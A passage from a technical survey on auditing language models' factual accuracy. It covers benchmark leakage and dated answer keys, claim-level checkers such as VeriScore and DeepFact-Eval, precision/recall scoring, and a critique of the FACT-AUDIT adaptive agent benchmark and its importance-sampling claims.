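| Read a dated database (AntiLeakBench) | Same templates, but different facts | Low for facts that began after the cutoff |
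| Run a script (Zhou and colleagues) | Answers differ from day to day | Low, since the answer may not exist until the test |
| Rotate part of the set (LiveBench) | Large overlap between neighboring versions | Low for the private sixth, higher for the rest |

Leakage is easy to confuse with ordinary learning. *UnSeenTimeQA* took 150 questions from each of three regularly updated benchmarks, including FreshQA and RealTime QA, with answers as of 2023. A GPT-4 version with training data up to December 2023 did 100–177% better, in relative terms, than one whose data ended in September 2021. The paper presents this as a contamination risk, but a newer model should know more about 2023 even if its training data contain none of the test questions. Either way, the questions still test what the model knows, but no longer test whether it can search.

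Scores from small releases are harder to compare. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 200 random questions will typically land within about 5.5 points of that. With 30 questions, a typical week of RealTime QA, the margin is about 14 points. With AraDynFact's 13,064 questions, it would be less than one point if the questions were independent, but it is somewhat larger because many come from the same articles. Even a sample this large can't correct for a new question writer that produces harder questions.

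Good version records prevent some false comparisons. Li and colleagues give each OKBench release a signature containing the generating model, its settings, the date and a random identifier, and ask users to publish the questions along with their scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, has a stricter rule that scores are comparable only within a version, or with a later version that added models and changed nothing else. In October 2026 its maintainers corrected an answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They had saved the models' original replies, so they could regrade that question without rerunning the models.

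### A record for each answer

If a benchmark stores only the latest answer, auditors can't use it to distinguish an outdated answer from an invented one. The format below also stores earlier answers. The source names and check dates are illustrative.

| Question | Answer | Valid from | Valid to | Source | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the next Winter Olympics be held? | Beijing | 2018-02-09 | 2022-02-04 | Olympic host announcement | 2026-12-01 |
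| Where will the next Winter Olympics be held? | Milan and Cortina | 2022-02-04 | 2026-02-06 | Olympic host announcement | 2026-12-01 |
| Where will the next Winter Olympics be held? | French Alps | 2026-02-06 | (blank) | Olympic host announcement | 2026-12-01 |

Here "next" switches to the following Games on the day of an opening ceremony, and each answer is valid up to, but not including, its end date. To grade a response, the auditor uses the row that covers the as-of date. "Milan" is correct for a date in 2025. If the as-of date is in December 2026, the auditor can report that wrong answer as outdated because it expired in February.

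A blank end date means only that the answer was still valid at the last check. If the as-of date is later than that, the auditor needs to look again or abstain. The last check also shows which entries are overdue for review. If an answer was never correct, the maintainer deletes its row and logs the correction. (Who should decide a disputed answer is a separate problem.)

Existing benchmarks supply parts of this record. Wikidata's start and end dates fill the two validity columns directly. FreshQA has sources and review dates, but its earlier answers are spread over dozens of old spreadsheets. According to *HoH* (2025), CLARK-News was the first benchmark to record how answers changed over time, but building it by hand limited its size.

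### How often to check

Suppose 2% of the still-valid answers expire each month. After *n* months without checks, the expired share is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 21.5% after a year. If someone checks and corrects every answer each quarter, the share never rises above 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The table applies the same calculation to other intervals and to a benchmark of 600 questions.

| Time between checks | Expired just before a check | Average over time | Lookups per year |
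|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5% | 0.2% | 31,200 |
| 1 month | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,200 |
| 3 months | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2,400 |
| 1 year | 21.5% | 11.2% | 600 |

At the six cents per search that Jiang and colleagues paid, checking 600 answers would cost $144 a year if done quarterly and about $1,900 if done weekly. Accuracy is a larger problem than cost, because human checkers rejected about 10.5% of the answers that the Jiang system retrieved. At that rate, a quarterly check would find most of the 35 answers that had expired, but it would also return wrong results for about 59 of the other 565. Copying the search results straight into the answer key would therefore leave it with more errors than before.

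It is safer to use the search to find disagreements and have a person settle them. In this example, that person would review roughly 90 disagreements per quarter, about a third of them real changes. Better search models would reduce the false alarms. The maintainers of KNOWS, a benchmark for web agents introduced in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), are similarly cautious. They promise to check their 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, and to switch to automatic checks only once those prove consistently accurate.

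Checking every question equally often wastes effort, because some answers change much faster than others. Suppose the 2% average comes from 120 of the 600 questions, whose answers expire at 10% a month, while the other 480 never change. Checking only those 120 each month takes 1,440 lookups a year, fewer than checking everything quarterly, and limits the expired share to 2% instead of 5.4%. Questions labeled stable still need an occasional check, because some of the labels will be wrong. Elections, award ceremonies and Olympic Games have known dates, so auditors can plan to review questions about them right after the event.

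Checking an answer only when its source page changes is not a good way to save work, because pages change too often. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) tracked for seven days web pages that searches returned for thousands of questions. For questions labeled timeless, it estimated that half of the pages would change within 22 days, even though the answers should not change.

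A steady monthly rate also hides sudden changes. Vietnam's reform took effect all at once on July 1, 2025, so a benchmark of Vietnamese addresses checked the day before would have been badly out of date. A quarterly schedule could have left those errors in place until the end of September. Maintainers can avoid this by running an extra check whenever a law, an election or a reorganization affects many of their questions at once.

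## Checking a long answer claim by claim

An auditor can compare a short answer with a stored reference answer, but no stored answer covers everything in a page of text. Most tools for auditing long answers therefore split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drop claims that can't be checked, search for evidence on the rest, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score.

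Suppose a target model writes, "India is currently the world's most populous country. It overtook China in 2023, a remarkable shift." The auditor should extract two claims, that India is the most populous country and that India overtook China in 2023. To do this, it must replace "It" with "India" and "currently" with a date, and leave out the opinion about the shift.

Min and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended it to other topics with SAFE, which uses Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) examined both tools and built a replacement, VeriScore, which researchers were still using in 2026.

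### Splitting the answer

FActScore breaks a text into atomic facts but leaves pronouns in place, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits" without the actor's name. SAFE adds steps to replace vague references and remove irrelevant claims. Like FActScore, it starts by extracting everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Song and colleagues also found that SAFE splits claims too finely. It turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house stopped being a museum, three of the four claims would become false, so one expired fact would count three times.

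VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any time or place needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names. Reviewers preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but they were choosing the list with the most verifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

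Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a tool called VERIFY for *FactBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. VERIFY uses the whole answer as context instead of a few sentences. It labels each piece of the answer by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer or question, and checks only the facts and claims, where a "claim" is a statement that may be subjective or depend on context. Of the 4,467 pieces that human annotators examined, both annotators considered only 82.6% checkable and self-contained.

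The number of claims extracted from an answer depends greatly on the tool. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on answers averaging 465 words. SAFE produced 94 claims per answer and VeriScore produced 34. The paper's own tool checked about 18 sentences per answer. It checks the parts of a sentence separately only when the sentence links many people, places or things in a complicated way.

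Even the same tool can split an answer into different claims each time it runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested five training methods meant to make models more accurate. They scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times.

For facts that change, the auditor has to fill in dates as well as names. "Last year" depends on when the model wrote the answer, so the auditor has to convert it to a calendar year before separating the claim from its context. If a claim uses "currently" or a plain present tense, the auditor has to add the as-of date. The first claim in the example would become "India is the world's most populous country as of December 2026".

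### Searching for evidence

VeriScore searches Google for the claim itself and collects up to ten results. This works poorly for an outdated claim, because searching for "China is the world's most populous country" favors pages that contain that statement. A neutral question with a date, such as "Which country had the most people in December 2026?", avoids the problem.

VERIFY writes a query, looks at the results and improves the query, over five rounds. *FIRE* (2024) instead has the model either give a verdict or write another query in each round, stopping as soon as it is confident. This reduced the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy.

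Much of that saving comes from relying on the model's parametric knowledge, so a model with outdated knowledge may confidently accept an old answer without running the search that would correct it. One safeguard is to require at least one search for every time-sensitive claim.

Searching again does not always help. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a similar loop on two small samples. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, accuracy rose from 38.1% with one search to 47.6%, a gain of six claims. On 55 claims from ClimateCheck, which covers climate science, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a loss of two.

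When the same study supplied the evidence stored with each benchmark, accuracy rose to 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck. The study concludes that poor retrieval limits these systems more than poor judging. That fits the AVeriTeC results, where better evidence removed most of the errors. On ClimateCheck, however, the judge still got 16 claims wrong with the right evidence, compared with 22 after a single search.

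Wang and colleagues found that a targeted second search helps more than a longer list of results. With ten results per sentence, GPT-4o-mini caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences in their test. With twenty, it caught 11%, perhaps because the extra text was distracting. When the tool instead ran a new search for the parts of a sentence that the first search had not resolved, it caught 52%, but the share of supported sentences it accepted fell from 95% to 89%.

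### Judging a claim

For each search result, VeriScore's judge receives the title, link and *snippet* (the few lines of text that a search engine displays). The judge labels a claim supported if the results back every part of it and nothing contradicts it, contradicted if a result contradicts any part, and inconclusive if the evidence for some part is missing or conflicting.

When people applied these rules to 320 claims, they found 176 supported and only nine contradicted. Another 128 lacked evidence for some part, and seven had conflicting evidence. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged everything except "supported" into one "unsupported" class. An outdated claim, an invented claim and a true claim whose evidence the search missed therefore all get the same label.

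VERIFY labels a claim "undecidable" when the evidence does not settle it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that some of these claims come from outdated training data. But if a source with a known date shows that a fact has changed, the evidence does settle the claim, and the auditor can report it as outdated.

Another tool, Factcheck-GPT, relies on its model's stored knowledge when it finds no evidence, an approach that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn is unreliable for new or updated information. Its verdicts on individual claims generally matched those of human annotators more often than VERIFY's did, but VERIFY's totals for whole answers tracked the human totals better. In all these tools one model gives the verdict, although other auditors have several models debate it.

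Old pages can outnumber new ones because websites often leave old articles online after the facts change. Suppose a search for the most populous country returns seven old pages that name China and three recent ones that name India. A judge that follows the majority will accept "China" and reject "India". Under VeriScore's rules, both claims are inconclusive and count as unsupported, because some pages support each claim and others contradict it.

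To resolve the conflict, the judge needs the date each page describes, which the title, snippet and link may not show. The publication date can mislead, since a page from last week may repeat an old figure and a 2026 page with historical tables is good evidence about 1990. It is therefore better to store both dates and compare the date described with the as-of date.

Newer evidence doesn't automatically overturn an old claim either. SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study found no increase, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) treat the label as overturned. However, the newer evidence covers a broader range of conditions, such as high blood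 pressure, so the original claim about serious events might still be correct.

### Why snippet-based checkers reject true claims

Amatya and colleagues had two researchers label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A low score from a tool like this can therefore be partly due to evidence that its search missed.

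A snippet may leave out the sentence that supports the claim. For technical claims, there may be no such sentence because the evidence is in a table or spread across several parts of a paper. When the judge can't find support in the snippets, it usually returns "unsupported".

These errors accumulate when an auditor rejects a whole sentence if any part lacks support. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of true claims. If its errors are independent, it will accept a true sentence containing four claims about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

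Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check research reports written by AI agents, where this problem is severe. It works as follows:

1. It reads the whole report to understand the context of the claim.
2. It writes several different search queries to cover the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves full documents, and a smaller model summarizes them.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to find details that the summary left out.
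5. It gives a verdict with reasons if the evidence is sufficient. Otherwise, it searches once more before answering.

They tested it on 621 sentences from 15 reports, with GPT-4.1 as the main model in every tool. The table gives the main results but omits costs for the snippet-based tools, which the researchers considered negligible.

| Tool | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported | Cost per sentence |
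|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | – |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

The snippet-based tools did worse than their accuracy figures suggest, because about 60% of the sentences were supported and a program that accepted every sentence would have beaten all three. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking, made the opposite mistake and accepted nearly every sentence. DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions appear to help it distinguish a document on the right topic from one that supports the exact claim.

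The comparison somewhat favors DeepFact-Eval, because human experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Its results on other benchmarks are therefore a useful check. It agreed with the existing labels on 84.6% of a set of SciFact claims and 82% of a sample from Factcheck-Bench, which covers general questions. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, it agreed with only 55% of the labels, although many of them look doubtful. The other tools were not tested on these benchmarks, so the size of DeepFact-Eval's lead is uncertain.

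Cost limits where an auditor can use this method. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. Grouping saves money because related claims share documents, but it reduced accuracy by seven points. An auditor could run a cheaper tool such as VeriScore first and send only the claims it rejects to DeepFact-Eval. This would suit ordinary answers, since VeriScore was 97% accurate on the claims it accepted, but on the research reports more than a quarter of the sentences it accepted were unsupported.

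### Turning verdicts into a score

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims. The evidence supports 16, contradicts two and doesn't address the other two. The usual score is *precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports, which here is 16/20, or 80%. If the auditor leaves out the two undecided claims, precision rises to 16/18, or 89%. Both figures are valid, but a comparison between models has to treat undecided claims the same way for each model.

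Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. An answer with four safe claims, all of them supported, scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also estimate *recall*, or how much of the expected information the answer provides. If C is the number of claims, S the number with support and K the number of facts expected, then:

- Precision P = S / C
- Recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

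F1@K combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. With K = 32, the 20-claim answer has a recall of 50% and an F1@K of about 0.62. The four-claim answer has perfect precision but a recall of 12.5%, so its F1@K is 0.22.

VERIFY's hallucination score, for which lower is better, instead counts each undecidable claim as half an unsupported one. It divides the total by the square root of the number of claims. The example scores (2 + 1)/√20, or 0.67. An answer twice as long with the same proportions would score 0.95. The formula is meant to keep length from masking errors, but it also gives longer answers worse scores when the error rate is the same.

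The choice of checking tool can affect the precision score more than the choice of target model. GPT-4o's answers to the hard prompts in FactBench scored 57% for precision with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. On the same prompts, VERIFY's scores for four models were within about seven points of each other.

Amatya and colleagues found similar effects within a single tool. They trained the same small Llama model with each of the five methods and scored its long answers with VeriScore. None of the methods substantially improved on the original model, and several scoring decisions changed the results more than the training did.

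Auditors must decide whether to credit true statements that do not answer the question. A model asked about a composer's career might add correct facts about the composer's birthplace. When the researchers stopped crediting irrelevant claims, the precision of methods that gave long answers fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general factual questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, and human reviewers agreed with only 55% of its removals.

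Answers with no claims cause a bigger problem. One of the methods, FAITH, trained its model to reply with a word or two, so VeriScore usually had nothing to extract. On the general questions, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when answers with no claims counted as zero and 0.781 when the researchers left them out. The ratio of the two scores implies that only about 13% of the answers contained any claims. The same choice affects the score of a model that replies, "My information may be out of date, so please check a current source." An auditor can show this effect by reporting the share of answers with no claims next to the precision score.

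The results also depend on the evidence used. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Most of the difference presumably comes from facts that the articles don't mention, so it is weak evidence about the models' accuracy.

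### Measuring what an answer leaves out

The weak point of F1@K is the choice of K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that a group of models makes in answers of the same type. What counts as a complete answer therefore depends on how many claims other models make. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, instead describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, which is never higher. If that reduced K from 32 to 16 in the worked example, recall would be 100% and F1@K would rise from 0.62 to 0.89.

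K also doesn't specify which facts an answer should include. A biography could reach full recall with 32 minor details while omitting the person's profession. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) therefore builds a list of expected facts for each question. Its system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts and merges duplicates. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how directly it helps answer the question and how central it is to the topic. The system combines the ratings into an importance weight, and recall is the share of the total weight that the answer covers.

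Suppose three expected facts have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and an answer includes only the first. Ordinary recall is 33% (1/3), but weighted recall is 57% (2/3.5).

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true of all six models they tested on biographies and on LongForm, a varied set of writing prompts. But on LongFact, a set of questions from 38 topics, three of the six had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 42.6% on recall and 38.6% on precision.

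The precision scores in that study are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.0% on biographies, compared with 35.1% in the study by Amatya and colleagues. The two studies used biographies of different people, but their different sources of evidence probably explain much of the gap. The lower score came from checking claims against retrieved Wikipedia text, and the higher one from searching the web for each claim. Low precision in the Wikipedia-based study often means that the retrieved text does not mention a claim, and such claims far outnumbered those the text contradicted.

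A flat list of expected facts doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two good answers may have no dish in common. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. Its checklists can require at least two items from a list of acceptable ones, or steps in the correct order. Each check is critical, valuable or background, and these groups contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the score.

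The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Its answers omitted the required content in 29.2% of the checks and contradicted it in 4.1%. The model's score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object in the photograph, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the object.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checklists and served as the main judge. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the models ranked in the same order, which is evidence against biased grading. The checklists may still favor the kind of content that Gemini tends to include, even though people reviewed and revised them.

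Lists of expected facts can go out of date, like any answer key. Jafari and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that each expected fact is true. If the list came from an old page and names a former minister, the judge will mark an answer incomplete when it names the current minister instead.

The penalty can be larger in GAMUT, which scores a contradiction lower than an omission. An answer earns one point for each check it meets and nothing for one it misses, but a contradiction loses two points and counts as two checks in the denominator. Suppose an answer meets nine of the ten checks in a group. If it omits the tenth, it scores 9/10, or 90%. If the tenth check is out of date and the answer contradicts it by giving the current fact, the score is (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 64%, which is 26 percentage points lower.

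## Letting agents write the test: FACT-AUDIT

The benchmarks described so far use the same questions for every target model. In an adaptive test, later questions depend on the mistakes a particular model has already made. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *FACT-AUDIT*, and presented it at the ACL conference in July. It uses five *agents*, which here are copies of GPT-4o with different instructions.

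The target model also has a different task, which is to act as a fact-checker. It reads a claim, labels it factual, non-factual or "not enough information", and writes a short justification. The results therefore bear on both what the model knows and whether it could serve as a judge.

### How the loop works

1. The Appraiser drafts a list of scenarios under three headings: complex claims, fake news and social rumors. One scenario, for example, is news with a mismatched headline.
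2. The Inquirer writes ten test cases for each scenario.
3. The Quality Inspector checks the cases against a list of requirements and rewrites any that fall short. If a case includes evidence, the system first runs a rough check through Wikipedia's search tool.
4. The target model responds. The Evaluator compares its response with a reference answer, writes a comment and gives a grade from 1 to 10.
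5. The Prober reads earlier cases with their grades and writes new ones meant to score below 3. This can continue for up to 30 rounds per scenario.
6. The Appraiser looks at the average grade for each scenario and at examples of failures, then proposes a new scenario in which the model may do badly. The loop repeats until the Appraiser has judged the list complete three times.

GPT-4o also produces the reference answers. Three copies vote on an answer, and another checks it and revises it if necessary.

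Each case uses one of three test modes. In the claim mode, the target model is given only the claim and has to rely on parametric knowledge. The evidence mode adds passages that are supposed to come from Wikipedia. The "wisdom of crowds" mode adds an invented social media conversation about the claim.

Auditing one target model takes about six hours and costs $25. The number of cases ranged from 810 to 1,200, depending on the model.

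### What counts as a failure

FACT-AUDIT reports three measures:

- The *Insight Mastery Rate* is the share of cases with a grade of 3 or below. Despite its name, a higher rate means more failures, so "failure rate" is a clearer term for it.
- The *Justification Flaw Rate* is the share of all cases in which the verdict was right but the justification was poor enough to bring the grade down to 3 or below.
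- *Grade* is the average grade, so higher is better.

Subtracting the Justification Flaw Rate from the failure rate gives the share of wrong verdicts. The table shows this share for nine of the 13 target models. All 13 were available by early 2025 and are several generations behind current models.

| Target model | Failure rate | Right verdict, poor justification | Wrong verdict | Average grade |
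|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.02% | 3.55% | 8.5% | 7.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.00% | 3.50% | 12.5% | 7.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.34% | 5.96% | 18.4% | 6.78 |
| Gemini Pro | 27.25% | 8.62% | 18.6% | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.76% | 8.14% | 23.6% | 5.91 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 34.10% | 12.38% | 21.7% | 5.83 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 39.70% | 26.78% | 12.9% | 4.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.79% | 23.34% | 31.5% | 4.34 |
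| Llama 2-13B | 57.28% | 19.50% | 37.8% | 4.25 |

Grading the justifications changes the models' ranking a lot. Gemma 2-9B comes eighth of the 13 on failure rate but third on wrong verdicts, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone choosing a model to label claims would care more about the verdicts.

A response with the right verdict can still fail because of a small error in its justification. GPT-4o correctly accepted the claim that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day, but its justification equated 35 inches with 91 cm. The attached evidence gave 91 cm as 36 inches, and 35 inches is 88.9 cm. The Evaluator gave the response a 2. It also criticized the response for not adequately addressing the special conditions such growth requires, although GPT-4o had mentioned them.

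The conversion is a real error, but some other failures are weak evidence of a model's factual accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly rejected a claim that a private organization had set up a secret moon colony for celebrities, but it got a failing score of 3 because its explanation was less detailed than the reference answer. One complaint was that it didn't compare the story to an earlier rumor about a Mars mission.

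Models failed less often when given evidence. In separate runs that each used a single test mode, GPT-4o failed 23.1% of cases with the claim alone, 15.4% with a conversation and 10.6% with evidence. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B (48.9%, 39.6% and 20.8%) and Llama 3.1-8B (68.8%, 45.3% and 38.2%).

### Importance sampling

Lin and colleagues describe their method as a form of *importance sampling*, a statistical technique for studying rare but important cases. The technique samples these cases more often than they occur in practice, then gives each one less weight to correct for the excess.

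Suppose 90% of the claims people ask a model about are easy, and it fails on 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it fails on half. Its true failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Now suppose an adaptive test of 1,000 cases draws 80% of them from the hard group. Each group's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the test.

| Cases | Share of real use | Number in test | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
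|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 200 | 10 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 45 |
| Hard | 10% | 800 | 400 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 50 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 410 | | 95 |

The raw score is 41%, more than four times the true rate. Weighting the failures brings it back to 9.5%.

In general, let p(x) be the share of real use made up of case x, q(x) its share of the test, and F(x) the model's chance of failing on it. Then:

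true failure rate = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. The formula works only if the test can draw every kind of case that occurs in real use.

Drawing too many hard cases can make the estimate less precise, even with the right weights. In this example, 1,000 randomly chosen cases would give a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The test with 80% hard cases has a margin of about 2.7 points, because only 200 of its cases are easy ones, which make up about 90% of real use. The best mix has about 20% hard cases, with a margin of 1.5 points. A test designed to find as many failures as possible is therefore poorly suited to estimating how often they happen.

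### Why FACT-AUDIT cannot reweight its score

To compute the weights, Lin and colleagues would need to know how often each kind of claim comes up in real use and how likely their agents are to write it. They acknowledge that neither is available in practice. Their implementation treats all cases as equally likely in the real world, even though people ask about some topics far more than others.

Researchers can compute weights when they choose cases from a fixed pool, because they set the chance of picking each one. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a model that takes little compute to predict which cases will be most informative, have only those labeled, and correct the average with a weight for each case. On text classification tasks, this typically reduced the estimate's error by 25–50% compared with random selection.

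But weights for individual cases can be unstable. If the cheap model gives a case a small chance of selection and the target model fails on it, that failure gets a very large weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that sampling with such weights did no better than random selection when models had to generate their answers. They instead sort the pool into groups by how much a smaller model's answers vary, sample at random within each group, and weight the groups by size, as in the table above. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

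FACT-AUDIT has no fixed pool, but an auditor could borrow part of this approach. The agents would propose the scenarios, and the auditor would collect real claims, sort them by scenario and test a random sample from each. The auditor would then weight each scenario's results by the number of real claims that fall into it. Weighting the Prober's own cases by scenario would not be enough, because the Prober also selects for difficulty within each scenario.

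### Is the raw score an upper bound?

Lin and colleagues don't weight the score, so they claim only that it is an upper bound on the model's true limitations. They argue that their agents sample where q is larger than p, so p/q is below 1 and leaving it out can only raise the score. Their formula averages one divided by the grade, but the same reasoning would apply to the failure rate.

The ratio can't be below 1 everywhere, because its average over the test distribution is 1. In the example, 20% of the test cases have a ratio of 4.5 and 80% have a ratio of 0.125, so the average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If the agents oversample some cases, they must undersample others, and those have ratios above 1.

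A limited audit could still happen to draw only cases with ratios below 1, missing the cases that count most toward the true rate. QuantEcon's lecture *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* shows how this happens with a closely related ratio. Its true average is 1, but this is hard to reproduce in simulations because the distribution has a very long tail.

There is one exception, but it doesn't make the argument valid. If the agents never write easy cases, the ratio is 0.1 for every case they do write. The weighted score is then 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which leaves out the failures on easy cases. The raw score of 50% is higher than 5%, but we can't infer anything about the true rate of 9.5% from that alone.

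The raw score is too high when the target model fails more often on the cases that the agents oversample, as in the 90/10 example. It can also be too low. Suppose 30% of real use concerns facts that changed recently, and the model fails on 40% of those cases and 10% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 19%, but if only 5% of the agents' cases are about recent changes, the raw score is 11.5%. Agents with outdated knowledge could easily produce a test like this.

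The results also cast doubt on how well the Prober finds hard cases. If it wrote harder and harder cases, the failure rate would rise. Lin and colleagues instead report that the rate falls as probing continues and then levels off, so the later cases must be easier for the target model than the earlier ones. They interpret this trend as a sign that the evaluation is becoming more comprehensive, which may be true.

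The Appraiser's search for new scenarios looks more effective. For Qwen2.5-72B, it added eight scenarios with failure rates above the model's average. One of them, reasoning about aggregated statistics, was among the model's two hardest scenarios for complex claims.

### Finding weaknesses and ranking models

The scores are most useful for deciding where to look for mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-7B failed 52.7% of cases about politics and 24.3% of those about healthcare. A developer could read the political failures, remove those that come from bad reference answers, and look for a pattern in the rest. This works even if the test is unrepresentative, because a confirmed mistake is real regardless of how it was found.

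These numbers don't show that Qwen2.5-7B gets half of all political questions wrong, or that GPT-4o has a 12% error rate in ordinary use. They are also a weak basis for a strict ranking, because each model is tested on different cases. For example, Llama 3.1-8B failed 47.5% of its cases, while the older Llama 3-8B failed 38.7%. The newer model may be worse at fact-checking, or the Prober may have been better at finding its weaknesses. Running both models on the combined set of cases would help to tell these explanations apart.

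GPT-4o's results vary between runs. In the main run, which mixed all three test modes, it gave wrong verdicts in 8.5% of cases. In the runs with a single mode, the figures were 6.4%, 1.8% and 6.9%. A mixture of comparable cases should fall between 1.8% and 6.9%, so the main run's cases were probably harder, or the Evaluator graded them differently. This kind of variation is much less likely to explain large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B.

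The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to filter test sets down to hard examples. The ranking of the tested models could change depending on which model did the filtering. Filtering also favored examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels.

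GPT-4o's first place calls for extra caution because GPT-4o also wrote the cases and reference answers and graded the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, mainly with translation into English from languages with little training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts and graded all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. The bias was larger when a model both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated themselves.

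GPT-4o was a strong model at the time and might have come first anyway. Xu and colleagues also found that a leading model can still reliably test much weaker ones. The doubtful comparisons are between the top models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The evidence for the test's quality

To check whether machine-written cases distort the results, Lin and colleagues replaced the Inquirer's cases with the same number of human-written ones from Pinocchio, a fact-checking benchmark. The failure rates barely changed. GPT-4o's rose from 14.05% to 14.24%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 38.97% to 39.62%, and Llama 3.1-8B's from 55.24% to 55.83%.

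This is good evidence that the Inquirer's starting cases are not unusually easy or hard. But the figures with machine-written cases match the main results for complex claims almost exactly, so the comparison apparently leaves out fake news and rumors. GPT-4o still wrote the follow-up cases and graded everything, so the comparison can't reveal a bias in those steps.

Lin and colleagues also had three professional fact-checkers review 600 randomly chosen samples. They judged 97.2% of the claims worth checking and approved 90.3% of the reference answers, 87.0% of the evidence and 81.8% of the invented conversations. They found 89.0% of the Evaluator's grades and comments acceptable.

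These are respectable figures for an automated system, but its error rate is high compared with the failure rates of the best models. If about 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a target model that made no mistakes could still fail about one case in ten, and GPT-4o's total failure rate is only 12%. As a target, GPT-4o may avoid many of these false failures by making the same mistakes as the reference answers, an advantage other models lack.

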